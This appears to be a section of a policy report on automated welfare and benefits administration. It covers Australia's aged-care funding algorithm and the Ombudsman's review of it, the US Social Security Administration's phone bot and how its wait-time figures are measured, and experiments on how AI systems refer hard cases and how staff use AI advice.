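In April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an investigation of the tool. Australia's Human Rights Commissioner and Age Discrimination Commissioner supported the investigation, and they consider human oversight and accessible review essential (Australian Human Rights Commission, *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026).

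The Ombudsman reported on 26 October that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the main concerns were that assessors could not change a result they considered clinically inappropriate, and that public information did not properly explain how answers lead to results. The department had also not complied with two recommendations of the Royal Commission into Robodebt, one on explanations, review and published algorithms, and one on an independent body to audit automated decisions.

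The Ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. The official meant that the formulas were simple enough to inspect, but the Ombudsman objected that outsiders had not been able to inspect them. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, eleven months after it became binding. The Ombudsman welcomed this but was not sure that outside experts could use the information to reproduce anyone's result.

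The department replied by citing the 22,000 trial assessments and the 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it had used to revise the algorithm. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool, under earlier legislation.

The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or how often people received the wrong one. Its report is good evidence that people cannot properly check or correct results, but it does not show whether the tool usually gives too little funding. Davy, in Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, cites media reports of people who received a lower funding level on reassessment even though their needs had grown. These reports are a reason to investigate, but they cannot show how common such cuts are, because families whose funding went up are unlikely to contact a journalist.

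Liao reports that Peter Willcocks, who sits on a panel that advises the government on aged care, has likened the tool to Robodebt. But Robodebt broke the law it was supposed to apply, while the Aged Care Rules require delegates to follow the algorithm. A claimant would therefore find it much harder to win the kind of test case that ended Robodebt, so people who object to the tool mostly need Parliament or the minister to change the Rules.

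### The bill and the minister's offer

In 2026, Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, introduced a bill that would again let qualified assessors change the algorithm's result when their clinical judgement indicated it was wrong. According to HelloCare (2026), decision notices would have to explain how the assessor had used the tool, and people assessed since November 2025 could seek a reassessment. The bill passed the Senate on 2 July, with only the governing Labor Party opposed.

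*Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the minister promised a change of his own that morning. He said the government would consult over the winter on legislation allowing delegates to escalate cases to the System Governor, the head of the department, who could then use discretion. He expected this to affect only a "small number of people" whose needs the tool did not capture neatly.

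He also warned that Ruston's bill would cost between A$6 billion and A$11 billion and extend waits by about five months. Egan calls these claims unsubstantiated. On the Inspector-General's figure of A$30,000 a year, A$6 billion would support 200,000 people at home for a year, or 50,000 a year for four years. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the tool fails only a small number of people. Both claims can be true only if assessors would override the tool far more often than they should, or if very many people would use the right to reassessment. The old figures on level-four packages give some support to the first possibility. The second could lengthen the queue, since reassessing someone with complex needs can take three hours.

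Ruston urged the government to bring the bill to a vote in the House of Representatives, but the law had not changed by October, when the Ombudsman reported that assessors still had no authority to replace a result. In late November, a Senate committee's interim report called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the committee found flawed scoring was causing severe delays and raising costs, and that older people were ending up in hospital before they received support. The scoring is unlikely to be the only cause of the delays, because more than 113,000 people were already waiting for an assessment before the algorithm became binding.

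### Who can send a complex case upwards

The government added an escalation pathway for complex cases in June 2026. A delegate who finds errors in a completed assessment can return it to the assessor, who can correct the answers and run the algorithm again. The table compares this pathway with the other ways to change an ongoing home-support result, including the review for exceptional circumstances that the government expects to start in January 2027. The last row will be accurate if this review follows the minister's July plan.

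| Route | Who starts it | Who decides | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the assessor | Delegate | The assessor amends the answers and the algorithm recalculates | The answers, and the result only if the formula gives a different one |
| Internal review | The older person or a registered supporter | The department | The decision, presumably within the same Rules |
| Exceptional circumstances, from January 2027 | Delegate | The System Governor | The result itself |

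Returning a case to the assessor would help the man whose showering the assessor recorded wrongly, but not the woman with motor neurone disease, whose answers are accurate. It could also encourage assessors to change accurate answers until the algorithm gives the level they think is right. An assessor who believes the woman needs more help might record that she is "completely unable" to do something she can still just manage. This would in effect override the algorithm without recording a reason, and it would make the data that the department uses to monitor and improve the algorithm less accurate.

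Craig Gear, who heads the Older Persons Advocacy Network, called the pathway "a sensible approach" but said several details, including how to appeal, still needed clarification. He wanted independent advocates to take part and the process to allow for needs that change after the assessment.

The January review is the first planned way for a human to change the funding level itself when the answers are accurate. But under the July plan, neither the older person nor the assessor who conducted the interview can start it. The assessor has to persuade a delegate, who then has to persuade the department, which is responsible for both the algorithm and keeping to the budget. The Ombudsman recommended a shorter process, letting the delegate replace a decision that was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation.

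The tests also differ in how they treat common cases. If the formula gives too little weight to memory problems, for example, it will underfund thousands of people who live alone with moderate dementia. Each of them would meet the Ombudsman's test of a clinically inappropriate result, but none would be exceptional, because their situation is common. An exceptional-circumstances review is therefore better suited to rare cases than to errors the algorithm makes consistently in common ones.

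A large number of referrals could also delay decisions. If delegates escalated 1% of 200,000 assessments a year, the department would receive 2,000 cases. It already receives about 1,700 review requests a year, and 383 were unfinished in early June. Older people with fast-moving illnesses would be among those most harmed by delays, and the government has not yet said how quickly the System Governor must decide.

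The Inspector-General had asked the government to give clinical assessors, by 31 December 2026, the power to override inappropriate results. The new review will miss that deadline even if it starts on time. The government has also commissioned an independent review of how the algorithm sets funding levels and priorities, and expects to publish the report in the first half of 2027. Officials will therefore have to decide the first exceptional cases before the independent review is finished.

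## United States Social Security: automated phone lines and access to staff

People who phone the United States Social Security Administration (SSA) first reach software that answers common questions, queues callers for staff and offers to call them back. The software does not decide claims, but it affects whether someone with an unusual problem reaches an official who can deal with it.

The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays retirement pensions, disability benefits, benefits for the families of workers who have died, and Supplemental Security Income (SSI). It put a conversational bot on its national 800 number in April 2025, while it was cutting staff. The agency reported to Congress that it had 56,645 permanent full-time employees in fiscal year 2024 and 48,430 in April 2026, a fall of 15%. A spokesperson said the bot allowed staff "to focus on more complex customer needs", according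 to *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*, an article by AARP, an organisation for older Americans.

### What happens to a call

The agency's internal watchdog described the system in an audit, the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025). With details from AARP's test calls, the steps are:

1. An automated voice asks how it can help, and the caller replies in their own words.
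2. The software matches the reply to one of 74 frequently asked questions and plays an answer. It can also do a few tasks, such as reporting the status of a claim or ordering a replacement Medicare card.
3. A caller who wants a person says "agent". Staff are available from 8 am to 7 pm on weekdays.
4. If the expected wait is over five minutes, the software offers a callback, and the caller keeps their place in the queue.
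5. The system rings back up to three times. It cancels any callback that staff have not reached by the end of the day, and the caller has to start again.

If every queue is full, the caller hears a message to try again later and the call ends. SSA calls this a "polite disconnect".

An SSA spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the bot matches words to common questions and does not generate the final response (also published in Government Executive, 2025), while AARP describes it as generative AI that learns as it goes. AARP's own test calls fit the agency's account better. When a tester asked twice how to estimate a benefit, the bot first recommended the website in general terms, then gave instructions mostly about applying online. A fixed answer is less likely to contain an invented rule, but it can't take account of the caller's circumstances.

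### Where callers drop out

John McGing, a former SSA employee, phoned the agency on behalf of his son to ask how to avoid an overpayment that it might later reclaim. KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* reports that the agency's phone bot kept giving stock answers and ignored his key presses until it seemed to malfunction and put him through to a person.

Kristen Dama, a lawyer at Community Legal Services of Philadelphia, told AARP that many of her clients have mental health or cognitive problems and need a trained person to help them explain what they want. When one client asked the phone bot whether SSA had processed a request to reconsider an overpayment, it responded with information about a railroad retirement programme and domestic partnerships. Dama said the bot had improved dramatically since its launch.

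Callers can ask to be referred to staff by saying "agent", but a caller who gets a fluent answer to the wrong question may not realise that the bot has misunderstood, and so may not know to ask. The bot can also end the call itself. In June 2025 four senators wrote to the agency about reports that the bot had hung up before answering callers' questions, and asked how its success was determined (Senate Finance Committee, 2025).

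The audit shows the outcomes of the 94 million calls to the national number in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025).

| Outcome | Calls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Automation handled the call | 35 million | 37% |
| An employee handled it, after a hold or a callback | 33 million | 35% |
| Abandoned | 23 million | 25% |
| Busy message | 3 million | 3% |

The "abandoned" category includes people who hung up while on hold or while using the automated services, people who missed all three callbacks, and people whose callback the agency cancelled at the end of the day. Between May and September 2025, 3.8 million callers hung up while using the automated services without completing anything, though some of them may have dialled the wrong number.

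Dolores Taylor, an 84-year-old in a remote Alaskan town, needed to update her bank details after closing an account. She told AARP that she requested a callback and never received one. The website then locked her out because it did not recognise her middle initial. The nearest suitable office was a flight or a six-hour ferry trip away. SSA had paused her payments, and a senator's office eventually got the problem fixed.

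### How SSA measures the wait

In October 2026, SSA announced that the average speed of answer on its national number had fallen to 5.6 minutes, from 28 minutes in fiscal year 2024 (*Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026*, 2026). It also said that no caller had received a busy message in the last six months, and that call routing and voice systems handled 40% of calls.

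The average speed of answer covers people who asked for an employee and eventually spoke to one. It counts only the minutes they spent on hold:

average speed of answer = total minutes on hold ÷ (calls answered after holding + calls returned)

This calculation counts someone who accepts the first offer of a callback as a call with zero minutes of waiting, even if the phone rings two hours later. It excludes people who give up or whom staff never call back.

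The measured wait depends heavily on whether callback waits are counted. In fiscal year 2025, staff answered 9.3 million calls from people who stayed on hold, and they called back in another 23.8 million cases. The average speed of answer was 15 minutes, and the average wait for a callback was 108.6 minutes. Including callback waits, the average time between asking for a person and speaking to one was about 93 minutes. Waiting for a callback is much easier than staying on hold, but a caller who works shifts or has to borrow a phone may not be able to answer when the call comes.

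Senator Elizabeth Warren's office tested the phone line in June 2025, when the official average wait was 13 minutes. Her staff made 51 calls, and a person answered 19 of them after an average of 102 minutes. The sample is small, and the result conflicts less with the official figure than it appears to if her staff stayed on hold instead of taking callbacks. It is harder to dismiss her staff's record that SSA dropped 23 of the 51 calls, and the auditors found that the agency did not measure dropped calls.

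The inspector general concluded that the Social Security Administration's (SSA) published figures were accurate, after auditors recalculated them from the agency's phone data and got the same numbers. SSA publicised this in *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025). However, the average speed of answer leaves out most of the time people waited.

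The improvement since then is probably real. The Social Security Administration (2026) reported an average hold time of 0.6 minutes for July 2026. If 72% of the people who reached staff took callbacks, as in 2025, the rest held for only about two minutes on average. The software does not offer callbacks when the expected wait is that short, so most callers must have got through quickly, unless nearly all of them were taking callbacks at busy times. The average of 5.6 minutes for the whole year is harder to interpret. At the 2025 callback rate, it would mean that callers who stayed on the line held for about 20 minutes, while the rest waited an unknown time for a callback, because the agency no longer publishes those waits.

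The comparison also depends on the starting point. The 28-minute wait for 2024 is an average over a year in which the wait fell from 42 minutes in November 2023 to 12 minutes in September 2024, after SSA moved to a new phone platform but before it introduced the bot. The wait then rose to 30 minutes in January 2025, when a new law on benefits prompted a surge of calls.

### What counts as handled

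The 40% figure depends on which calls SSA uses as the total. Between October 2025 and April 2026, self-service handled 13.2 million calls. That was 27% of the 48.3 million calls the national number received, or 37% of the 36 million SSA counted as served. The annual 40% figure may use the second total, cover a summer when the bot handled more calls, or include calls that the software routed to a person.

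Until April 2025 the agency also counted each automated response as a call, so someone who asked about both a replacement card and an office address was counted as two calls. By the agency's count, self-service handled 24.7 million calls between October 2024 and April 2025, nearly twice as many as in the same period a year later. The old counting method may therefore explain some of the 65% rise in callers served that the auditors reported for fiscal year 2025.

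Even an exact count would not show whether callers got what they needed. Suppose the hotel cleaner from the first section receives US disability benefits and gets a demand to repay money after working the double shift in August.

| Day | What happens | How SSA would probably count it | Minutes in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The bot gives a general answer about overpayments and the call ends | Automation handled the call | Not included |
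| Tuesday | The cleaner accepts a callback, but staff do not reach it by the end of the day | Abandoned | Not included |
| Wednesday | An employee rings back after an hour but cannot correct the record | An employee handled the call | 0 |
| Thursday | The cleaner holds for 20 minutes and an employee corrects the record | An employee handled the call | 20 |

One person needed four calls to solve one problem, but SSA would report this as three callers served out of four, with an average speed of answer of ten minutes. The repeat calls made the agency look busier and more productive.

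In fiscal year 2025, 87% of callers who answered SSA's post-call survey said that the agency had resolved their issue on first contact. However, the survey goes only to people who spoke to an employee, so it leaves out the 35 million calls that automation handled. SSA does collect comments on those calls through its website.

An average of 87% could hide much worse results for complex cases, as with the error rates in the first section. If four-fifths of the people surveyed had routine questions, and staff resolved 95% of those but only 55% of the complicated ones, the average would still be 87%.

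### Reaching a person who cannot help

People with complicated problems often need to reach a particular local office, because its staff are responsible for their case. In 2025 SSA began sharing calls between field offices to cut waiting times. Michigan Public's *Your call to a local Social Security office may be picked up* (2025) reports that employees warned that calls often went to staff with no jurisdiction over the caller's case. The agency said it wanted to meet callers' needs at first contact.

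A May 2026 survey suggests that claimants still had trouble getting issues resolved after waits on the national number had fallen. *Social Security Administration Customer Service Challenges* (2026), by the National Coalition of Social Security and SSI Advocates and NOSSCR, draws on 187 responses from advocates and claimants' representatives in 34 states, Washington, D.C. and Puerto Rico. Nearly half said they could rarely or never resolve a client's issue with one contact, and more than 70% typically needed at least three. A Vermont respondent wrote that waits might be falling but "callers are not getting help once they get through".

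Advocates take on cases that clients could not resolve alone, so these results do not represent ordinary callers. They are more useful as evidence about complex cases, and they differ sharply from the agency's 87% figure.

One Californian client had to complete an interview with SSA before SSI payments could start. He stopped halfway because he wanted his attorney, or the person he hoped would manage his money, on the line. The office scheduled a second call but never made it. It then recorded the first interview as complete and refused the claim because he had not sent information he did not know anyone had asked for. Staff at another office helped at once, but only the office responsible for his case had the right specialist. They arranged an appointment for July, five months after the first interview.

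SSA told the auditors that staff on the national number do not transfer callers to other employees, so a caller who reaches the wrong person may have to call again. Indiana's call centres had a similar weakness because no one there was responsible for a claimant's case. SSA now plans to connect callers to staff with the relevant expertise, which should help, provided the software identifies the problem correctly and the employee can change the record.

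### Moving staff to the phones

Staff answered about 12% more calls from October to April of fiscal year 2026 than in the same months of fiscal year 2024, with 15% fewer employees in the agency as a whole. Calls answered by staff rose from 16.3 million to 22.9 million on the national number and fell from 14.7 million to 11.8 million at field offices, while self-service handled 5.7 million. These figures do not support the simplest criticism of the bot, that it has replaced conversations with staff.

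SSA achieved this partly by moving people from other work. In July 2025, it began assigning about 1,000 field office employees a day to the national number, and the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5. Calls had also fallen from their spring peak, but the bot had already been running for three months, so the timing suggests that the extra staff contributed at least as much as the software to the summer's improvement. In a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, Jessica LaPointe, president of the union council that represents SSA staff, argued that the reassignments undermined the commissioner's view that technology would solve the agency's customer service problems.

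The reassigned employees do not do their field office work on the days they answer national calls. The auditors did not examine whether this harmed local service, but managers said they had found no major problems, and average waits in field offices fell. *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*, from the left-leaning think tank the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, is more critical. It reports that SSA moved another 500 field office staff and 800 claims processors to the phones between December 2025 and January 2026. Many had no experience of serving the public and received only a few hours' training. Callers may get through sooner, but their claims may be late because the staff who would have processed them are answering phones.

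Evidence on SSA's backlogs is mixed. The number of cases waiting at its processing centres fell from 6.2 million in April 2025 to 4.9 million a year later. But the number of people waiting for a disability appeal hearing rose by more than 73,000 between January 2025 and February 2026, to nearly 344,000. SSA correctly says that it has cut the backlog of new disability claims by 23% since 2024, but the fall came in fiscal year 2025. The backlog then rose slightly, from 885,180 claims at the end of that year, according to SSA's *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027*, to 911,000 in the October 2026 announcement. State agencies do much of the work on these claims, so the phone reassignments are probably not the main cause of the rise.

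The performance report sets a target of three minutes for the average speed of answer in fiscal year 2027. It also lists better "call containment", which means finishing calls without staff, among the achievements of the new phone system. It sets no target for the share of callers whose problem the agency resolves. These measures give managers good reason to shorten waits but little reason to find out whether the same people keep calling.

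### When field offices closed

The best evidence on what happens when people lose help from SSA staff predates the bot. In *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), the economists Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li studied how field office closures affected disability benefits. Staff in these offices help people apply, for example by explaining the forms and the evidence required.

Deshpande and Li compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs later. Both groups eventually lost an office, so they were more alike than areas with and without closures would have been. As with Wu and Meyer's comparison of Indiana's counties, the estimate is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends.

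The number of disability recipients fell by 16% in the affected areas and did not recover, while applications fell by only 10%. The largest losses were among people with moderately severe conditions and people with little education. If 50 of every 100 applicants would normally have received the benefit, there would be 90 applications and 42 awards after a closure, so ten fewer applications would mean eight fewer awards. Either the people who gave up were unusually likely to qualify, or some of those who still applied had weaker evidence because nobody had helped them.

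In Indiana the burden of applying mostly deterred better-off people, but these closures screened out many applicants who met the disability rules. Both results can hold because income and medical eligibility are different things. People with moderately severe conditions have more to prove than people whose diagnosis alone qualifies them, so they have more to lose when help disappears.

The 16% figure from the study of office closures can't be applied to phone automation. The bot gives callers another source of answers instead of taking away a place to get help, and some who would once have heard a busy message now get an answer. The commissioner says that no field offices have closed. In addition, the study measured new disability awards, but many of the problems that advocates report concern payments after an award. SSA also changed its national phone service for the whole country at once,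 so there is no unaffected region for comparison.

The study may be more relevant to the staff reassignments, because Deshpande and Li found that crowding at neighbouring offices appeared to matter more than longer journeys or a lack of information. Moving several employees to the phones at an office that stays open could have a similar effect on people who need help with an application, unless appointments and online services make up for the lost staff time.

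### Data on resolved problems

SSA could test its claims about complex cases by tracking each problem instead of each call. It would need to record the type of problem, such as a lost card, a change of bank account or a disputed overpayment, and whether the same person contacted the agency about it again within, say, 30 days. The record would have to include visits and calls to local offices, because someone who gives up on the national number may try there next. It would also need to show when the agency completed the action the caller requested, since a promise to pass on a message doesn't resolve the problem.

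The results would have to be broken down by type of problem and by whether the call ended with the bot, a callback or an employee, because the bot might do very well on replacement cards and badly on overpayments. A low rate of repeat calls would not be enough by itself, because people who have given up do not call again. Interviews with a random sample of callers whose problem was still open would help show whether people had stopped calling because their problems were solved or because they had given up.

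SSA already has some of what it needs to study how automated phone lines affect claimants. It reviews transcripts of conversations with both staff and the bot, and in fiscal year 2025 it moved all 1,231 field offices to the same phone platform as the national number. If SSA introduced automated answers at those offices on different dates, researchers could compare disability applications between early and late offices, much as Deshpande and Li did with office closures. As of the 2025 audit, however, SSA did not survey callers who dealt only with the bot, and it could not report the median wait to reach an employee.

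## Experiments: how systems refer hard cases and how staff review AI advice

People who phone the US Social Security Administration can ask for an employee, but first they have to notice that the bot has misunderstood them. Software that identified difficult cases itself would spare claimants that work, but it would help them only if staff then judged those cases well. Researchers have run experiments on both referral and staff judgement, mostly using statistical models and language models (which generate text) rather than the rules-based software most agencies use.

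### Setting a confidence threshold

Rules-based software refers a case to staff when a prewritten rule applies, such as Trelleborg's rule about changed circumstances. A statistical model allows a more general method because it can give each prediction a confidence score, usually the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. The agency sets a threshold, and the model decides claims whose scores meet it, leaving the rest to staff.

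Suppose a model predicts whether each of 1,000 claimants qualifies for a benefit, and auditors then check every prediction.

| Model's confidence | Claims | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 600 | 12 |
| 80% to 95% | 250 | 25 |
| Below 80% | 150 | 45 |

The next table compares three policies, assuming that staff spend two hours on each referred claim and get 10% of them wrong.

| Threshold | Decided by the model | Model's errors | Referred to staff | Staff hours | Staff errors | All errors |
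|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 82 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82 |
| 80% | 850 | 37 | 150 | 300 | 15 | 52 |
| 95% | 600 | 12 | 400 | 800 | 40 | 52 |

Raising the threshold from 80% to 95% cuts the model's error rate from 4.4% to 2.0%, but it takes another 500 staff hours and prevents no errors overall. Staff get 10% of the extra 250 claims wrong, the same share as the model did. If the agency had only 300 hours, staff would have 45 minutes for each of the 400 claims and would probably make more mistakes than before. The right threshold therefore depends on how good the staff are and how much time they have. An agency could also set a higher threshold for refusals than for grants, because wrongful denials tend to do more harm.

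### Confident mistakes

A confidence threshold helps only if difficult claims score below it, and unusual claims often don't. The score reflects how closely the data resemble past cases with a particular outcome, not whether the data describe the person correctly. In the South African example, a cousin's bus fare pushed an unemployed woman's deposits over the income limit. A model trained on deposit totals could refuse her with high confidence, because her total looks the same as if she had earned the money.

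In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a model to find fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses the fluid in patients without a tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

Jones and colleagues tested referral on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. As the model referred more cases, average accuracy rose on all five, but accuracy for the lowest-scoring group fell on one set of photographs and sometimes rose and sometimes fell on three other datasets. On the fifth, which tested whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, that group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the model referred half of all cases. The next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so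 the gap between the two groups grew from 12 points to 20.

The same thing could happen in the benefits example. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 claimants have irregular pay, and they account for 10 of the 12 errors the model makes with at least 95% confidence.

| | Everyone | Regular pay | Irregular pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Model's accuracy with no referral | 91.8% | 93.7% | 75% |
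| Claims referred at the 95% threshold | 400 | 340 | 60 |
| Model's accuracy on the claims it still decides | 98.0% | 99.6% | 75% |

The system refers 60 of the 100 people with irregular pay to an official. Decisions for the other 40 are no more reliable than before, and the agency would have little reason to check them because overall accuracy is high.

Jones and colleagues also worked out when referral helps or harms a group. They gave each prediction a margin, which equals the confidence score if the prediction is right and minus the score if it is wrong. (A score of zero means the model is completely unsure.) If a group's margins are symmetric around their average and meet a further condition on their shape, the model's accuracy on that group before any referral determines whether referral helps or harms it.

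Bell curves meet both conditions. Suppose the model refers every case with a score below one standard deviation of the margins. Its accuracy would rise to 82% for a group on which it was right 69% of the time, but fall to 32% for a group on which it was right 40% of the time, because the model tends to be more confident about the second group when it is wrong.

No referral threshold can fix this, so the change has to be made in training. When Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate across groups, referral improved results for every group. Such training requires every past case to be labelled by group. An agency could probably label cases with irregular pay, but it can't label circumstances that its forms never recorded.

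None of the five datasets concerned benefits, so these gaps could be much larger or smaller for welfare claims. But the same mechanism can arise wherever a shortcut works for most people and fails for a minority, and treating money in a bank account as income is one such shortcut.

### Claims with missing facts

When an essential fact is missing from a claim, nobody should decide it yet, however confident the model is. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models detect such gaps in claims for US unemployment insurance, which pays people who lose a job through no fault of their own.

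Colorado's labour department gave the researchers the guidance it uses to train its staff. The researchers used it to write scenarios in which the claimant was clearly eligible, was clearly ineligible, or had left out something an official would need to know. They gave four leading AI platforms each scenario with the relevant law and guidance. When information was missing, the right answer was to wait for more facts, but the platforms did so only 15% of the time on average and otherwise granted or refused the claim. More elaborate instructions, including an explicit direction to wait when information was missing, led the platforms to withhold decisions on clear cases too.

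The researchers got better results by splitting the task into steps:

1. List what the law and guidance require for this type of claim.
2. Extract the facts from the claimant's account.
3. Compare the two lists and record every requirement that the facts do not settle.
4. Decide only if nothing is outstanding. Otherwise, report what is missing.

This method was right in 89% of all scenarios. One scenario shows why the list matters. A worker quits within a week of a permanent pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour, in an area where the job usually pays $32 to $38. The claim seems strong, but under the guidance it also depends on whether the worker objected to the cut and whether the cut applied to everyone in the same job. Neither fact is in the account, so an official would have to ask.

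A checklist can find a missing fact only if the guidance mentions it, and it cannot detect a misleading one. The researchers in this test knew what was missing because they had controlled which facts each scenario contained, but real claimants leave things out in less orderly ways. The agency also has to follow up on the missing fact, which Brazil's INSS failed to do for some farmers with pending years. Even so, the result is promising for complex cases, because a list of missing facts gives an official a reason to contact the claimant and, unlike a confidence score of 62%, shows what to ask. Michigan had no such safeguard when, as Afane and colleagues recount, its automated unemployment system falsely accused more than 20,000 people of fraud.

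Some cases are difficult because of a pattern over time rather than a missing fact. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that wanted to know why some families' cases stayed open longer than necessary. They ran language tools, including the open model Llama 3.1, on caseworkers' notes to see whether families were meeting the goals in their service plans. The tools could flag progress and departures from the plan, but they missed the cases in which a social worker had to use professional judgement to see where things were heading, which were the cases staff most wanted help with. The study covers only one agency in a different field, and newer models may read case notes better.

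### Automation bias and selective use of advice

Once a case reaches an official, the usual worry is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice more than a person's. Controlled experiments have not always found it. In one, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias in this experiment or in a second one. Participants may still have followed bad advice from the algorithm and the expert equally often.

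The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. This is selective use of advice, in which people accept a recommendation more readily when it fits what they already believe.

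Police officers in the Netherlands behaved similarly in *‘Just like I thought’*, where they used a realistic mock-up of a system that predicts crime. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and explaining a recommendation did not change their trust in it. An experienced officer might therefore catch a bad recommendation that conflicts with what they know, but is likely to accept a biased one if they share the bias.

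For welfare claims, this suggests that staff review will work worst when a wrong refusal seems plausible. An official who thinks that people with irregular earnings tend to hide income has little reason to question software that refuses one of their claims. Laws that require human oversight of automated decisions depend on officials noticing such errors.

### Caseworkers with a chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to benefits work. Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP, the food benefit that Indiana automated. The caseworkers help people apply for benefits but do not decide claims. Most cover a dozen or more programmes, so few specialise in any of them.

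The researchers based the questions on errors that auditors find in real SNAP cases, such as unreported income or a wrongly applied deduction, and at least two experts checked each answer. A typical question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Only clients who are over 60 or disabled can.

A control group of 31 caseworkers saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each one. The suggestions came from language models, but the researchers chose in advance which would be right and which wrong, so that the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53% for some caseworkers to 100% for others. This design measures how people respond to advice of a given quality, so the results should stay useful as the models improve.

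Caseworkers without chatbot suggestions got 49% of the questions right, and those with suggestions averaged 70%. A chatbot that was 53% to 73% accurate raised the score by 8 points, and one that was at least 96% accurate raised it by 27 points. These averages combine very different effects, and the researchers separated them for the 35 questions that had appeared with a wrong suggestion.

| Question | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Incorrect suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to break even |
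|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

The last column is calculated from the unrounded scores. On easy questions, a correct suggestion adds about 10 points and an incorrect one subtracts about 45, so the chatbot has to be right 81% of the time to help. On hard questions the sizes of these effects are reversed, and almost any chatbot better than a random guess would help.

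The figure for easy questions needs some caution because only four of the 35 questions were easy, and the researchers classed them as easy because the control group had done well on them. The control group may have done well on some of them by luck, which would exaggerate the fall, but luck is unlikely to account for a drop of 45 points.

The results for hard questions are the best evidence in favour of such tools. A caseworker who knows the ordinary rules but has never dealt with, say, a self-employed client's deductions is three times as likely to give the right answer with good advice. Claimants with unusual circumstances are the most likely to raise such questions. But with or without the chatbot, caseworkers scored lower on questions whose answer depended on a combination of the client's characteristics.

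In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues conclude from the same trial and a later pilot that these tools especially help newer staff. Chen and Esposito work for Nava, which developed the chatbot. Gosciak and colleagues, however, found that years of experience were only weakly related to accuracy. Knowing the particular rule probably matters more than time in the job. Only 4% of the caseworkers said they were very familiar with the material, so even someone with ten years' service could be a beginner on a given question.

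### Ignoring good advice

Caseworkers could not tell how good their chatbot was. The accuracy they perceived had almost no correlation (0.04) with its real accuracy. They reported following the suggestions about 70% of the time, and Gosciak and colleagues found no significant difference in how often caseworkers agreed with good and bad chatbots.

Some caseworkers replaced right answers with the chatbot's wrong ones, and others rejected its correct suggestions. Caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions still got just 65% of the hard questions right, when copying the chatbot would have scored 100%. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau", which begins when the chatbot is around 80% accurate. Nava's chatbot was 85% accurate on the multiple-choice questions, so it was already past that point. As chatbots get better, a larger share of the remaining errors will come from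 caseworkers not using correct advice.

A general warning that the chatbot makes mistakes would not solve this, because it could make people distrust its correct suggestions too. Gosciak and colleagues think that quoting the policy word for word might work better, since a caseworker could then check the rule. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) gives some support to this idea. In the study, 46 physicians made 736 decisions with and without help from a language model. The model's help improved their accuracy overall, but they also adopted some of its wrong answers. Doctors who had started with a wrong answer corrected it when they judged that the model's citations supported what it told them.

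The doctors' result is only an association, since questions with good supporting citations may be easier for everyone. It also seems to conflict with the Dutch police study, in which explanations had no effect on trust. The results may differ because a citation lets the reader check the answer against another document, while an explanation is only more text from the same system. Checking also takes time. In the SNAP experiment, caseworkers spent a median of about 37 seconds on each question with the chatbot and 38 without it. The suggestions made them more accurate but saved almost no time, and 37 seconds is not long enough to read a policy manual.

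### A trial with real decisions

The most encouraging evidence comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a US county, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random selection of families, they could also consult a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the child's risk of being placed in foster care within two years. Using the score was voluntary, and teams looked at it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

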